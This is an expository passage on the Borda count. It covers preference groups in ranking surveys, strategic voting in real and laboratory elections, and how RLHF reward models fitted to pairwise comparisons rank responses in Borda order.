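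Choulakian and Allard point out that these voters distribute points between the two blocks in only 27 of the 210 possible ways. This results from how the group was selected, not from people's preferences for sushi, because only 27 ways give the lower block 12 points or fewer. If people ranked at random, about 13 per cent of them would have totals this low, but the actual share is almost four times as large. The first group is therefore much too big to be a product of the selection.

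After removing that group, Choulakian and Allard found three more of a reasonable size.

| Group | Voters | Highest β | Lowest β | Crossing index (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,418 | Fatty tuna 7.62, sea urchin 6.31, salmon roe 5.92 | Cucumber roll 0.97, egg 1.94 | 27.3 |
| 2 | 955 | Fatty tuna 6.15, sea eel 5.97, shrimp 5.92 | Sea urchin 1.44, salmon roe 2.45 | 35.4 |
| 3 | 662 | Fatty tuna 7.31, salmon roe 6.62, tuna 6.30, tuna roll 6.00 | Six items between 2.8 and 3.8 | 27.3 |
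| 4 | 347 | Squid 6.67, sea urchin 6.50, salmon roe 6.43, shrimp 6.16 | Six items between 2.8 and 3.7 | 35.3 |

Sea urchin is second in the first group and last in the second. An average over everyone would put it somewhere in between and misdescribe people in both groups. Fatty tuna, however, is at the top in three of the four groups, so its high position on an overall scale would be informative about most of the sample.

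In the last two groups, only the division between the four favourites and the other six items is clear. Those six are so close together that their order on the scale means little. For the first group, Choulakian and Allard used 95 per cent confidence intervals to identify ties, and found that tuna tied with sea eel, and squid with tuna roll. Those intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the group's membership as fixed, although the method had selected the members for their agreement.

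Choulakian and Allard call the remaining 618 people, 12.36 per cent of the sample, a noisy group of outliers. They regard the ability to identify such people as an advantage of their method over mixture models. But a ranking that fits none of the four groups isn't necessarily careless or abnormal, since someone may have a settled taste for both sea urchin and egg.

### Five candidates for president of a professional association

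In the American Psychological Association's 1980 presidential election, 5,738 of the 15,449 ballots ranked all five candidates. William Bevan and Charles Kiesler were research psychologists, Max Siegle and Logan Wright were clinical psychologists, and Ira Iscoe was a community psychologist. Kiesler won under the association's rules.

Huang and Guestrin (2010), in *Uncovering the Riffled Independence Structure of Rankings*, report how many times each candidate came in each place, which is enough to calculate β for the complete ballots. The last two columns give Choulakian and Allard's values for their two largest groups.

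| Candidate | β, all voters | First places | Last places | β, group 1 | β, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bevan | 2.16 | 1,053 | 851 | 3.15 | 1.28 |
| Kiesler | 2.08 | 1,609 | 1,326 | 3.55 | 0.83 |
| Wright | 2.01 | 1,129 | 1,165 | 1.15 | 3.31 |
| Siegle | 1.91 | 1,172 | 1,341 | 0.85 | 3.30 |
| Iscoe | 1.84 | 775 | 1,055 | 1.31 | 1.28 |

The two groups have strong and opposite preferences. Group 1, with 31.0 per cent of the voters, prefers the researchers, and group 2, with 23.7 per cent, prefers the clinicians. Yet the overall scale is almost flat, with every candidate within 0.16 of the midpoint of 2, so someone who saw only this scale might conclude that the members hardly cared who won.

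Choulakian and Allard also found a third and a fourth group, with 14.2 and 12.0 per cent of the voters, but consider only the first two groups meaningful, given what was known about the candidates. A comparison with random voting supports this view. If all 120 rankings were equally common, the rankings that make up each of the first two groups would account for 20 per cent of the ballots, and those that make up each of the next two for 16.7 per cent. The first two groups are larger than this, and the next two are smaller. The method will produce a third and a fourth group whether or not their members share a view of the candidates.

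*A Generalization of Spectral Analysis with Application to Ranked Data* (Diaconis, 1989) provides independent evidence for the two camps. It analyses the same ballots with a method similar to the analysis of variance, splitting the counts of the 120 rankings into parts, much as Saari's decomposition does for three items. One part describes how often each candidate comes in each place. The next describes how often each pair of candidates occupies each pair of places, beyond what the single-candidate part would predict.

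*Representations and the symmetric group* (2024) reproduces two of the pair effects. Bevan and Kiesler fill the top two places on 376 more ballots than the simpler parts predict, and Siegle and Wright do so on 296 more. (The paper labels the first pair clinicians and the second academics, the reverse of Choulakian and Allard's description.) The Borda scale β depends only on the single-candidate part, which has squared length 298, so the larger pair part, with squared length 459, has no effect on it.

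According to Choulakian and Allard, Diaconis concluded that voters support one pair of candidates or the other and then choose within that pair, with Iscoe in the middle, perhaps closer to the clinicians. Their own results match this closely. The agreement matters because the taxicab results for all three surveys come from the people who devised the method, and Diaconis had already reached the same conclusion using a different one.

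### Other ways to describe a divided electorate

A common kind of mixture model gives each type of voter a central ranking and makes other rankings less likely the further they are from it. Each type is then like an electorate in Condorcet's model, with a single true order. Brendan Murphy and Donal Martin fitted such models to the psychologists' ballots in 2003, measuring distance by the number of swaps needed to turn one ranking into another. The best model had five types of voter by one statistical criterion but only one type by another. Two of the five central rankings differ only in the order of the last two candidates, Siegle and Wright, which Choulakian and Allard consider an unimportant difference.

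Mixture models therefore still require judgement about how many groups there are. But they assign a probability to every ranking, so a researcher can check how well they predict ballots not used to fit them. The taxicab method is exploratory and makes no such predictions, but it doesn't assume that each group has one central ranking. In the sushi survey, the largest group in a mixture model by Valeria Vitelli and colleagues has nearly the same order as Choulakian and Allard's first coherent group, but contains only 27.56 per cent of the voters instead of 48.36 per cent. The coherent group is larger partly because it includes anyone who clearly prefers the upper block, whatever their order within it.

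Huang and Guestrin divide the items instead of the voters. In their model, *riffled independence*, named after a way of shuffling cards, voters rank two sets of items separately, such as fruits and vegetables, and then interleave the two lists. If the two rankings and the interleaving are independent, a division of ten items into four and six requires 4! + 6! + 210 = 954 probabilities, compared with 3.6 million for a full description of the rankings. Huang and Guestrin divide the sets repeatedly to obtain a tree.

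For the sushi survey, their tree puts the three kinds of tuna together, egg with cucumber roll, and sea urchin with salmon roe. The coherent groups differ in a similar way. Sea urchin and salmon roe are both in the upper block for the first group and the lower block for the second, and the three kinds of tuna move together between the third and fourth groups. People's opinions of these items go together under two quite different methods, so this result is stronger than the exact groups from either method.

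Huang and Guestrin also tested how stable their results were by drawing 200 new samples from the data at each of several sample sizes and counting how often the same branches of the tree reappeared. Choulakian and Allard report no such check on their groups, so it is hard to know whether another 5,000 people would divide the same way, particularly since each group depends on which voters the earlier steps removed.

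A measure of polarisation can describe how divided a group is without permanently assigning anyone to a camp. One such measure counts how many of the voters' pairwise disagreements with Kemeny's ranking disappear when each voter is compared with the nearer of two central rankings instead. With four items and two equal, opposite camps, a single ranking disagrees with the average voter on three of the six pairs, and two rankings remove all the disagreement. If all 24 rankings are equally common, a single ranking again averages three disagreements, but two opposite rankings only reduce this to 1.83. β is flat in both cases. Unlike the search for coherent groups, this measure can show no division, since a second ranking doesn't reduce disagreement when the voters are unanimous.

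In the German survey, Kemeny's ranking is C≻A≻B≻D, with 4,254 total disagreements. Adding the other materialist ranking, A≻C≻B≻D, removes 1,059 of them. Adding a postmaterialist ranking, D≻B≻C≻A, removes 1,054. By this measure, the division between prices and order is as important as the one between material and liberal aims, which helps explain why the mixture models found two materialist classes.

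Voters can also be polarised over a single item. With five candidates, the variance of a candidate's Borda score is 2 if every place is equally likely. Calculated from Huang and Guestrin's table, the variance is 2.39 for Kiesler and 1.74 for Bevan. Both have a β close to the midpoint, Kiesler because many voters placed him first and many placed him last, and Bevan because more voters placed him in between.

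All these methods assume that the ballots show voters' real preferences. *Riffled Independence for Efficient Inference with Partial Rankings* (2014) reports that the fitted tree for the psychologists' election reflects the political coalitions but underestimates Kiesler's votes. It suggests that members may have deliberately ranked strong candidates from the other camp low. If they did, the two camps' real preferences are closer together than their Borda scales are.

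## Strategic ranking in elections and laboratory votes

A voter who knows that the Borda count will be used may have a reason to rank the items dishonestly. In the five-voter profile, A's three supporters can stop B from winning by falsely ranking B last, a tactic called *burying*. The table shows the honest ballots, the result if A's supporters bury B, and how the other two voters can respond.

| The three submit | The two submit | A | B | C |
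|---|---|---|---|---|
| A≻B≻C | B≻C≻A | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| A≻C≻B | B≻C≻A | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| A≻C≻B | C≻B≻A | 6 | 2 | 7 |
| A≻B≻C | C≻B≻A | 6 | 5 | 4 |

In the third row C wins, although all five voters prefer B to C. A's supporters would then do better to return to their honest ballots, which gives the fourth row. The other two voters would then do better to return to their own honest ballots, which gives the first row again. B's β ranges from 0.4 to 1.4 across the four rows, although no voter's preferences change.

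A's supporters are safer if only two of them bury B. A then wins with 6 points to B's 5 and C's 4, and the other two voters can at best force a tie between A and C. But the three supporters have to agree on which of them will vote honestly.

Burying has a larger effect on longer lists. A voter who honestly puts A first and B second gives A a one-point lead over B. Moving B to the bottom of a list of m items raises the lead to m − 1 points, so with ten items one dishonest ballot helps A against B as much as nine honest ones.

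### Three theoretical results

*(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?* (Kube and Puppe, 2008) starts from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which covers every rule for choosing among three or more items. If voters can have any preferences, dictatorship is the only rule under which nobody can ever gain by voting insincerely. In the five-voter profile, a single insincere A≻C≻B ballot ties A and B at 6, so one voter is enough to make A win if ties go to A. The theorem doesn't establish how often such chances arise or whether a voter could recognize one. It also applies to plurality voting and instant runoff, so it isn't an argument against the Borda count in particular.

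A single voter who knows everyone else's ballot has a simple way to look for a useful lie, which is to put the favourite first and the others in reverse order of their current totals. For two voters acting together, the problem is NP-hard, even if they know all the other ballots. With m candidates, each of the two must distribute the scores 0 to m − 2 among the rivals so that their combined points don't push any rival past the favourite. But this difficulty concerns the worst cases on long lists. With three or four candidates the pair can try every combination, and in experiments quick approximate methods found the best manipulation 99 per cent of the time.

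*Social Choice in the South Seas* (Reilly, 2002) quotes Saari as saying that the Borda count minimizes the chance that a small group can manipulate the result. A simple case suggests why equal steps might help. Suppose A and B are in a close race, C is the third candidate, and the three places are worth 1, s and 0 points. A voter who ranks A≻B≻C can add s to A's lead over B by burying B in last place. A voter who ranks C≻A≻B can add 1 − s by moving A up to first place, a tactic called *compromising*. Under plurality voting (s = 0), burying gains nothing, but compromising gains a full point, the most possible. The Borda count (s = ½) limits each gain to half a point.

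A small group can change the result only when the race is already close, but political parties are large groups. Green-Armytage (2013), in *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, simulated elections under eight rules and checked whether a group of voters of any size could gain by voting insincerely. Hare's rule was the least vulnerable, and the Borda count was among the most vulnerable, along with Coombs's rule, approval voting and range voting (in which voters rate each candidate separately). This doesn't contradict Saari's finding, because he compared the Borda count with other scoring rules, and Hare's rule isn't one.

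### The French Academy and Kiribati

Historians disagree on whether the Institut de France gave up the Borda count in 1800 or 1803. Stefansson (1991), in *Borda's method applied*, gives the later date and says that Napoleon had it abolished. According to a familiar story, the members had learned to manipulate the count, and Borda replied to complaints about this that he had meant his scheme only for honest people. The story doesn't include how many members manipulated it.

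A much better record comes from Kiribati, a Pacific island state whose members of parliament used a Borda count until 2002 to nominate presidential candidates. Each member ranked four people, who received 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, and the four with the highest totals went on to a national plurality election. In 1991 there were eight contenders from four political groups. Reilly reproduces the count from a study by Howard Van Trease.

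| Candidate | Group | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teannaki | Government | 16 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 78 |
| Teiwaki | Waaki ae Boou | 12 | 2 | 1 | 13 | 69 |
| Boanareke | Government | 0 | 14 | 13 | 0 | 68 |
| Tinga | Waaki ae Boou | 0 | 11 | 13 | 4 | 63 |
| Tito | Opposition | 10 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 53 |
| Bamatang | Opposition | 0 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 32 |
| Teitiniman | Reitan Kiribati | 0 | 1 | 11 | 0 | 25 |
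| Tentoa | Reitan Kiribati | 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 22 |

The government and Waaki ae Boou, a group of independents, had agreed to exchange votes. The figures fit a plan in which members of each group ranked their own leading candidate first, the two groups' minor candidates second and third, and the other group's leading candidate fourth. Only four contenders received any first preferences, and two of them were eliminated, including Tito, the popular leader of the opposition. Boanareke and Tinga advanced in their place with no first preferences. Teannaki became president, while Boanareke and Tinga, who did not campaign, together got less than 10 per cent of the national vote.

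The Borda count was only partly to blame for this result. Judging by first places, the two allied groups had about 28 of the 41 votes, and a majority of that size could have filled all four places just as easily if each member had had four equal votes. But the result does show that a Borda total can be a poor measure of support when voters rank strategically. Boanareke finished 15 points above Tito, though hardly anyone in Kiribati can have thought that Boanareke had more support.

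### Nominating extra candidates

The two dummy candidates helped because the allies could give them points that might otherwise have gone to a rival. Extra candidates can also change a result when every voter ranks honestly.

Suppose eleven voters stand at the points 0, 1, 2, ..., 10 on a political line, and each ranks the candidates by distance. A stands at 5 and B at 6.5, so A wins by 6 votes to 5. B's party then nominates two more candidates further out on the same side, C at 8.5 and D at 10.5. When the head-to-head votes are added up, A has 6 + 7 + 8 = 21 points, B has 5 + 8 + 9 = 22, C has 17 and D has 6. B now wins because it is closer to the new candidates and so gets more votes against them than A does. None of the candidates are clones in the strict sense.

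Under plurality voting, the same nominations would hurt B, because C and D would take some of B's first-place votes. Green-Armytage finds that, of the eight rules, plurality gives losing candidates the most reason to withdraw. A party that expects a Borda count instead has reason to fill the ballot with weaker versions of its own candidate.

### Nauru and Slovenia

Nauru, another Pacific island state, has elected its parliament since 1971 by a rule that gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. Its Secretary for Justice, Desmond Dowdall, persuaded the cabinet to adopt the rule as a simpler alternative to transferring votes. Voters must rank every candidate, and each district elects two or four members.

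These points bring the rule closer to plurality voting. In the five-voter profile, A gets 3.67 points, B 3.5 and C 2, so A wins when all the ballots are honest. They also limit what a voter can gain by burying a candidate. A voter who ranks A first and B second gives A a lead of half a point over B, and moving B to the bottom can at most double that lead, however many candidates there are. Compromising is more effective, because moving a candidate from second place to first doubles the points that candidate gets from the ballot.

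Reilly found no evidence of damaging strategic voting in Nauru's general elections, but also very little evidence that it was absent. He argues that strategic voting in a mass election takes more information and coordination than voters are likely to have. Nauru is a weak test of that argument, because most of its districts had only a few hundred voters and the country had no formal parties. Later returns from Nauru and Slovenia give more reason to doubt that voters there rank candidates sincerely.

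Slovenia uses the Borda count to fill the two seats reserved for its Italian and Hungarian minorities. Each minority contains two or three rival interest groups, and the count was meant to elect someone acceptable to all of them. But voters don't have to rank everyone, and only about 42 per cent rank a second candidate, so the count comes close to a plurality vote. The result also depends on how officials score unranked candidates, who each received 1 point instead of 0 in 2008.

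### Incomplete ballots

If a voter ranks only k of the m candidates, those k can get their usual scores, from m − 1 down to m − k, but the definition of a Borda score doesn't specify scores for the rest. Terzopoulou and Endriss, in *The Borda Class*, compare three ways to score them. *Pessimistic* scoring gives every unranked candidate 0. *Optimistic* scoring gives each of them m − k − 1, as if they all shared the next place. *Averaged* scoring gives each of them (m − k − 1)/2, the mean of the remaining scores.

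The three can disagree in a very small election. One voter ranks A≻B and stops, one names only B, and one ranks C≻D≻A≻B.

| Scoring | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 | B |
| Optimistic | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | A and C tie |
| Averaged | 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | A and B tie |

Terzopoulou and Endriss adapt Young's axioms to such ballots. They keep consistency and neutrality, add anonymity, continuity and monotonicity, and restrict cancellation to items that every voter ranks above all the rest. These axioms allow any rule that scores ranked items in the usual way and gives all unranked items the same lower score. Adding a different axiom for each of the three rules singles out that rule.

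- For pessimistic scoring, the number of other items left unranked makes no difference to how an unranked item fares.
- For optimistic scoring, adding one more name at the end of a ballot makes no difference to whether the items above it win.
- For averaged scoring, all the items tie if every head-to-head contest is tied, which is Young's original cancellation axiom.

Anyone who wants β to still summarize the margins should therefore use averaged scoring. It counts each pair of unranked items as a tie, so the formula linking β to the margins still holds and every ballot still contributes m(m − 1)/2 points. Pessimistic scoring has neither property, and under it an item can win the count despite losing every pairwise contest. Terzopoulou and Endriss give an example in which four voters name only A, while five rank all four candidates with A last and spread the higher places evenly. A loses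 to each of the others by 5 votes to 4 but wins the count by 12 points to 10. Under averaged scoring, A still gets 12 points, but the other three get 14 each.

The choice of zero on the Borda scale can decide an election when some ballots are incomplete, though it is only a convention when all are complete. Fox and Bruyns (2025), in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, rescored 421 American elections held between 2004 and 2023, nearly all of them under instant runoff. One was a two-candidate race in San Leandro, California, in 2018, in which Aguilar beat Thomas by 11,902 votes to 11,358. If a first place is worth 2 points, a second place 1 and a blank 0, Thomas wins by 30,286 points to 30,226, because more of Thomas's supporters than Aguilar's left the other candidate off their ballots. Aguilar wins if a second place is worth 0, like a blank.

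Fox and Bruyns also tested the *modified* Borda count, in which a voter who ranks k candidates gives the first k points, the second k − 1, and so on down to 1. This removes any reason to leave names off, but a voter who knows only one candidate can give that candidate only one point. The table shows how often, in per cent, each problem was possible. In the first column, ranked candidates get from m points downwards and unranked candidates get 0.

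| Problem | Blanks get 0 | Averaged | Modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Condorcet winner loses | 4.8 | 3.1 | 5.5 |
| Voters could gain by ranking fewer candidates | 46.6 | 22.3 | 0 |
| Voters could gain by compromising | 10.0 | 13.8 | 20.4 |
| Removing losing candidates changes the winner | 3.3 | 4.3 | 9.6 |

The two middle rows count elections in which some set of voters could have changed the result if they had known the other ballots and acted together. They don't measure how many voters would have tried. They also leave out burying, which Fox and Bruyns did not test. With three candidates and averaged scoring, a voter takes half a point from their second choice by leaving that candidate off the ballot, and a whole point by burying them. In the last row, the parties chose their candidates with instant runoff in mind, so removing some of those candidates can't show whom the parties would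 have nominated for a Borda count.

### Laboratory votes

Researchers can't tell from real ballots whether voters were honest, but in the laboratory they can set people's preferences by paying them according to which item wins. Kube and Puppe did this in 2006 with 144 people at the University of Bonn, in committees of three that chose among four items by Borda count. One member preferred A≻B≻C≻D, another B≻A≻C≻D and the third C≻B≻A≻D. If all three are honest, B wins with 7 points to A's 6 and C's 5.

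Only the first member knew the others' preferences. That member could make A win by submitting A≻D≻C≻B, which gives A 6 points and B and C 5 each. Making A win earned the member an extra 1.50 euros. The informed member voted at the same time as the others in half of the sessions and after seeing their ballots in the other half. Everyone played each role once and learned the results only at the end.

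| What the first member knew | Share who voted to get a better result |
|---|---|
| The others' preferences | 11 and 17% |
| Their preferences and their ballots | 50 and 52% |

Each row gives two figures because Kube and Puppe used two sets of payments, to see whether people would refrain from manipulating if it made the payments less equal. They found no such effect. (The second row counts only the cases in which a better result was possible.)

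Few people manipulated successfully, but informed members still submitted their true ranking only 31 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for uninformed members. When informed members hadn't seen the others' ballots, 47 per cent moved B, their second choice, to first place. Many explained that they wanted to avoid C or D. The fear was reasonable, because the ballot that elects A leaves A only one point ahead, and a single mistake by another member could have let C win. In a later experiment, 96 new subjects had no information about one another, and 81 per cent of those with the first member's preferences ranked the items honestly.

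The cautious ballots don't change the winner, but they increase B's lead over A from one point to three. To anyone who reads β as a scale, B therefore looks far more popular than it is, and an analyst who checked only whether the right item had won would miss the error.

Kube and Puppe regard their figure of about one half as an upper limit on successful manipulation in practice, since real elections are more complicated. That seems too optimistic for committees like Kiribati's parliament. Their subjects couldn't learn from earlier rounds or talk to one another and had little at stake, while the members of parliament had allies, experience and a presidency to win.

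Bassi (2015), in *Voting systems and strategic manipulation*, compared the Borda count with plurality and approval voting in the laboratory. Voters were honest most often under plurality, and they also most often cast a best response, meaning a vote that served them as well as any could. They did both least often under the Borda count. They also gained less from misreporting under it, perhaps because the best ballot is much harder to work out. The experiments in *Voting for Compromises*, which also included the Borda count, give some reason to think such findings extend beyond small groups, since elections with 30 and 1,200 voters reproduced the results from groups of six.

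### How often the rules agree on real ballots

In most real elections, the Borda count and majority rule pick the same winner, though they can disagree in constructed examples. In *The Unexpected Empirical Consensus Among Consensus Methods*, Michel Regenwetter and colleagues studied four five-candidate elections of the American Psychological Association and found strong statistical support for agreement among the Condorcet, Borda and plurality results. But on the complete ballots from the association's 1980 election, Bevan wins the Borda count and Kiesler wins under plurality.

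Of the 421 American elections that Fox and Bruyns rescored, 419 had a Condorcet winner, and the averaged Borda count failed to elect that candidate in about 3 per cent of them. In the random three-candidate elections described earlier, the Borda count failed to elect the Condorcet winner about 10 per cent of the time. In the 228 American elections where a candidate had a majority of first places, that candidate lost once under the averaged count.

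Condorcet winners are nearly as common in other political elections. *BallotRank* (2026) reports a Condorcet winner in 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections. Only 74 per cent of 22,309 online polls, which tended to have many options and few voters, had one. Voting rules agree much less often when there is no Condorcet winner. In the data sets of *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), the share of elections in which two rules choose the same winner is then 27 to 48 percentage points lower.

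The link between β and the margins explains why conflicts are rare when there is one. Subtracting B's β from A's gives

β_A − β_B = d_AB + ½ × (the sum of d_Ak − d_Bk over all other items k).

The first term is A's margin over B, and the second compares how the two do against everyone else. B can finish ahead in the Borda count despite a majority for A only if the second term favours B and is larger in size than the first. In the five-voter profile the terms are 0.2 and ½ × (0.2 − 1) = −0.4, so B finishes 0.2 ahead. If voters broadly share an order, a candidate who beats B will usually also do better than B against the rest, so the two terms will usually have the same sign. Worst-case examples combine a narrow majority for A with a large second term in B's favour.

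A real conflict of this kind arose in the 2021 Democratic primary for Queens borough president in New York, with 195,096 ballots. Richards beat Crowley head-to-head by only 1,069 votes, while Crowley's lead over the third candidate, Van Bramer, was 5,717 votes larger than Richards's. Half of 5,717 is more than 1,069, so Crowley would have won the averaged Borda count. The only case in which a majority favourite would have lost under the Borda count, a 2022 election for the Alaska House of Representatives, looks more like the five-voter profile. The Republican, Vance, had 52 per cent of the first places, but most supporters of the independent Flora who ranked anyone else put Vance last. Flora would have won by 92.5 points. Vance would have won if 186 of the 735 people who ranked Vance first and Flora second had ranked only Vance.

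Almost all of these ballots come from elections under other rules, so the voters had no reason to rank a candidate insincerely low to change the Borda totals. Fox and Bruyns acknowledge the problem but expect strategic voting to have little effect on how often majority favourites or Condorcet winners lose. Their example of the August 2022 special election for Alaska's seat in Congress suggests otherwise. Peltola won under instant runoff, but Begich was the Condorcet winner and would have won the averaged Borda count by about 25,000 points. Of Peltola's supporters, 47,407 ranked Begich second and Palin last. If about 22,200 of them had moved Begich to last place to help Peltola, Palin would have won the Borda count.

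## AI reward models that rank by Borda score

Developers of AI chatbots also have to combine many people's preferences into one scale. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), annotators see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developers use these choices to fit a *reward model*, usually a neural network, that gives each response a number. They then train the chatbot to produce responses with high numbers, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. Under ideal conditions, the reward model puts the responses in the order of β, although the developers don't set out to hold a Borda count.

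### Why the fitted order is the Borda order

For a prompt with m possible responses, let p_jk be the share of annotators who prefer response j to response k. The Bradley–Terry model gives each response j a number v_j and predicts that an annotator prefers j to k with probability g(v_j − v_k), where g(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). If two responses have equal numbers, each is preferred half the time. If one number is higher by 1, that response is preferred 73 per cent of the time.

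Fitting the model means choosing the numbers that make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. With unlimited data on every pair, in equal amounts, these numbers minimize the sum of −p_jk log g(v_j − v_k) over all ordered pairs. Setting the derivative with respect to v_j to zero gives

(the sum of g(v_j − v_k) over all rivals k) = (the sum of p_jk over all rivals k).

The right-hand side is β_j, since an item's average Borda score is the sum of its vote shares against its rivals. Dividing both sides by m − 1 turns them into average win rates. The fitted model therefore matches every response's average win rate exactly, even if its predictions for individual pairs are wrong.

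Let f(x) be the sum of g(x − v_k) over all m responses. At x = v_j, the sum includes g(0) = ½ for response j itself, so f(v_j) = β_j + ½. Since f is the same for every response and always rises with x, a response with a higher β has a higher v.

If annotators are unanimous about some pairs, the best-fitting values of v may grow without limit, so developers often add a small penalty on large values. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) show in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that with this penalty, each observed average win rate equals the fitted one plus a constant times v. Both terms rise with v, so the order is still the Borda order.

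Suppose the five voters are annotators and A, B and C are responses. B's fitted number is about 0.31 higher than A's and 1.55 higher than C's.

| Pair | Annotators' choices (%) | Model's prediction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60 | 42 |
| B over C | 100 | 82 |
| C over A | 40 | 22 |

The model predicts that A usually loses to B, but three of the five annotators prefer A to B. Every prediction in the table is too low by the same amount, about 18 points. As with the least-squares line, the errors form a pure cycle.

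The mathematician Ernst Zermelo derived the equality of win rates in 1929, in a paper on tournament results. Halpern, Micha and colleagues trace its later history in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026). Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry found it again in 1952, and Lester Ford in 1957, but they all assumed that the Bradley–Terry model was true. In that case the items have a single latent order, which the Borda order would be expected to match. Lowell Anderson and colleagues stated the theorem in nearly its present form in 2009, and Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to reward models in 2023.

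Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the Borda count is the only scoring rule computable from pairwise vote shares. Kelly and Qi's theorem on balanced rules implies the same result. A reward model fitted to those shares therefore can't rank by any other scoring rule, though it could rank by a majority-based rule such as Copeland's.

### From rewards to behaviour

In the ideal case, the trained chatbot gives each response with probability proportional to its original probability times e^(tv), where t increases as the penalty for drifting weakens. If the original chatbot gave A, B and C equally often, then with t = 1 the trained one gives B 51 per cent of the time, A 38 per cent and C 11 per cent. With t = 10, it gives B 95 per cent of the time. Training can therefore make the chatbot almost always give a response that has only a small lead on the scale, even when most annotators prefer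 another response.

Halpern and colleagues say the Borda order favours compromise responses over polarizing ones. In the five-voter profile, B is the compromise response because nobody ranks it last. But the Borda order only tends to favour compromise, since every response gets the same reward when two equally large camps rank the responses in exactly opposite orders.

### Hidden context

Annotators may disagree because they have different values, follow different instructions or know things that the data don't record. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects annotators' choices but isn't an input to the reward model. The fitted scale averages over this hidden context.

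One example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. The developers ask users whether they like seeing information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less often. Suppose that 80 per cent of users lose 1 unit of utility from seeing the information and 20 per cent gain 20. The information raises average utility by 3.2 units but loses 80 per cent of its comparisons. With only two options, the Borda count is the same as majority rule, so the problem here comes from relying on comparisons, and switching to a majority-based rule would not help.

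The Borda order matches average utility under the condition given earlier, that annotators' utilities vary in the same way for every response. The grant violates this condition because its value varies so much between users.

To prove that comparisons can't always reveal the order of average utilities, Siththaranjan and colleagues compare two populations that both value A at 0. In one, half the people value B at 3 and half at −1, for an average of 1. In the other, half value B at 1 and half at −3, for an average of −1. Both populations split evenly between A and B, so any method that uses only comparisons must give the same answer for both, and that answer is wrong for at least one.

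Random errors don't solve the problem, even if people make more of them when they care less. If the Bradley–Terry model holds for each annotator separately, a response wins 75 per cent of comparisons when every annotator puts it 1.1 ahead. It also wins 75 per cent when half of them put it 10 ahead and the other half are indifferent, though its average lead is then 5. Procaccia and colleagues prove that even with two such annotators and two responses, the error in the estimated average has no upper limit.

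### An early test on merged labels

Siththaranjan and colleagues first tested the theorem on artificial data in which the items were the numbers from 0 to 1. Every annotator valued an item below 0.8 at its own number. For any other item a, half the annotators valued it at 2a and half at 0, so its average utility was still a. The fitted values closely followed the Borda scores instead of the average utilities. For example, an item with an average utility of 0.9 has the same Borda score as one that everybody values at 0.4.

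They then used real chatbot responses to test a reward model that estimates a mean and a spread for each response. A wide spread is a sign of hidden context. *Explained variance* is the share of variation in utility that comes from differences between the responses' means. It was 0.89 for choices based on helpfulness, 0.77 for choices based on harmlessness, and 0.53 when the two sets were merged without labels showing which was which. A second version of the model gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41, respectively.

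This is an early result from a small model, and the researchers built the conflict into the data. The original prompts revealed which objective applied, because many in the harmlessness set were meant to elicit harmful behaviour. The researchers therefore had another language model, GPT-3.5, relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite objective. The test shows that the method can detect a known conflict, but it doesn't measure how much hidden context ordinary training data contain.

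The researchers also used the spread to rank responses more cautiously. They collected 187 prompts that had tricked one chatbot into a harmful response but not another. An ordinary reward model fitted to the merged data preferred the harmful response 25 per cent of the time. When the researchers ranked responses by a pessimistic estimate, the 1st percentile of each response's distribution, the two versions of the new model preferred the harmful response 20 and 13 per cent of the time. Both versions were about two percentage points less accurate than the ordinary model at judging helpfulness.

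### The responses in the sample

β counts every rival equally, but a reward model counts each rival in proportion to how often it appears in the comparisons. Halpern and colleagues therefore define a response's Borda score as its chance of beating a response drawn at random from the sample. In the five-voter profile, suppose A and B appear equally often. If C makes up less than a fifth of the sample, A gets the highest reward, and if it makes up more, B does.

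The theorem also requires the two responses in each pair to be independent draws from that sample. If the developers never compare A with C, for example, the fit puts A above B, as HodgeRank did, even though B wins a larger share of its comparisons than A does.

Near-duplicates also change the sample, but less obviously. Chatbots often give the same answer in slightly different words, so the number of versions of an answer may depend more on how developers collect responses than on what people like. If the sample contains three versions of C and one each of A and B, B's lead over A grows from 0.31 to 1.10. The model then predicts that A beats B only 25 per cent of the time, although the annotators' preferences have not changed.

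Procaccia and colleagues fix this by weighting the responses. They place the responses in a space where similar ones are close together. Each response's weight is the share of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other response. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of the weights of the two responses compared. Together, the versions of C get roughly the weight that one of them would have alone, as in Nehring's remedy for clones. In a case study with answers to one prompt and language models as annotators, adding near-duplicates changed the standard fit much more than the weighted one.

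The repair depends on the choice of space, because someone still has to decide which responses count as similar. An answer that covers a large region of the space gets a large weight even if people don't care about the differences within that region. Halpern and colleagues similarly say that the repair replaces the task of finding duplicates with the task of defining closeness.

### When a formula restricts the scores

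The proof assumed that each response could have any score. A real reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared, so it calculates each score from features of the response. As a result, it can rank one response below another even when everyone prefers the first.

Suppose the model scores four responses by a weighted sum of length and accuracy.

| Response | Length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
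| W | 0 | 0 |
| X | 0 | −0.01 |
| Y | 1 | −1 |
| Z | 2 | 0 |

Every annotator gives accuracy a weight of 0.1, while 60 per cent give length a weight of 1 and 40 per cent give it −1. Everyone therefore prefers W to X, which is the same length and slightly less accurate. On every other pair, 60 per cent prefer the longer response. Fitting the model to all six pairs gives weights of about 0.25 for length and −0.04 for accuracy, so X scores higher than W.

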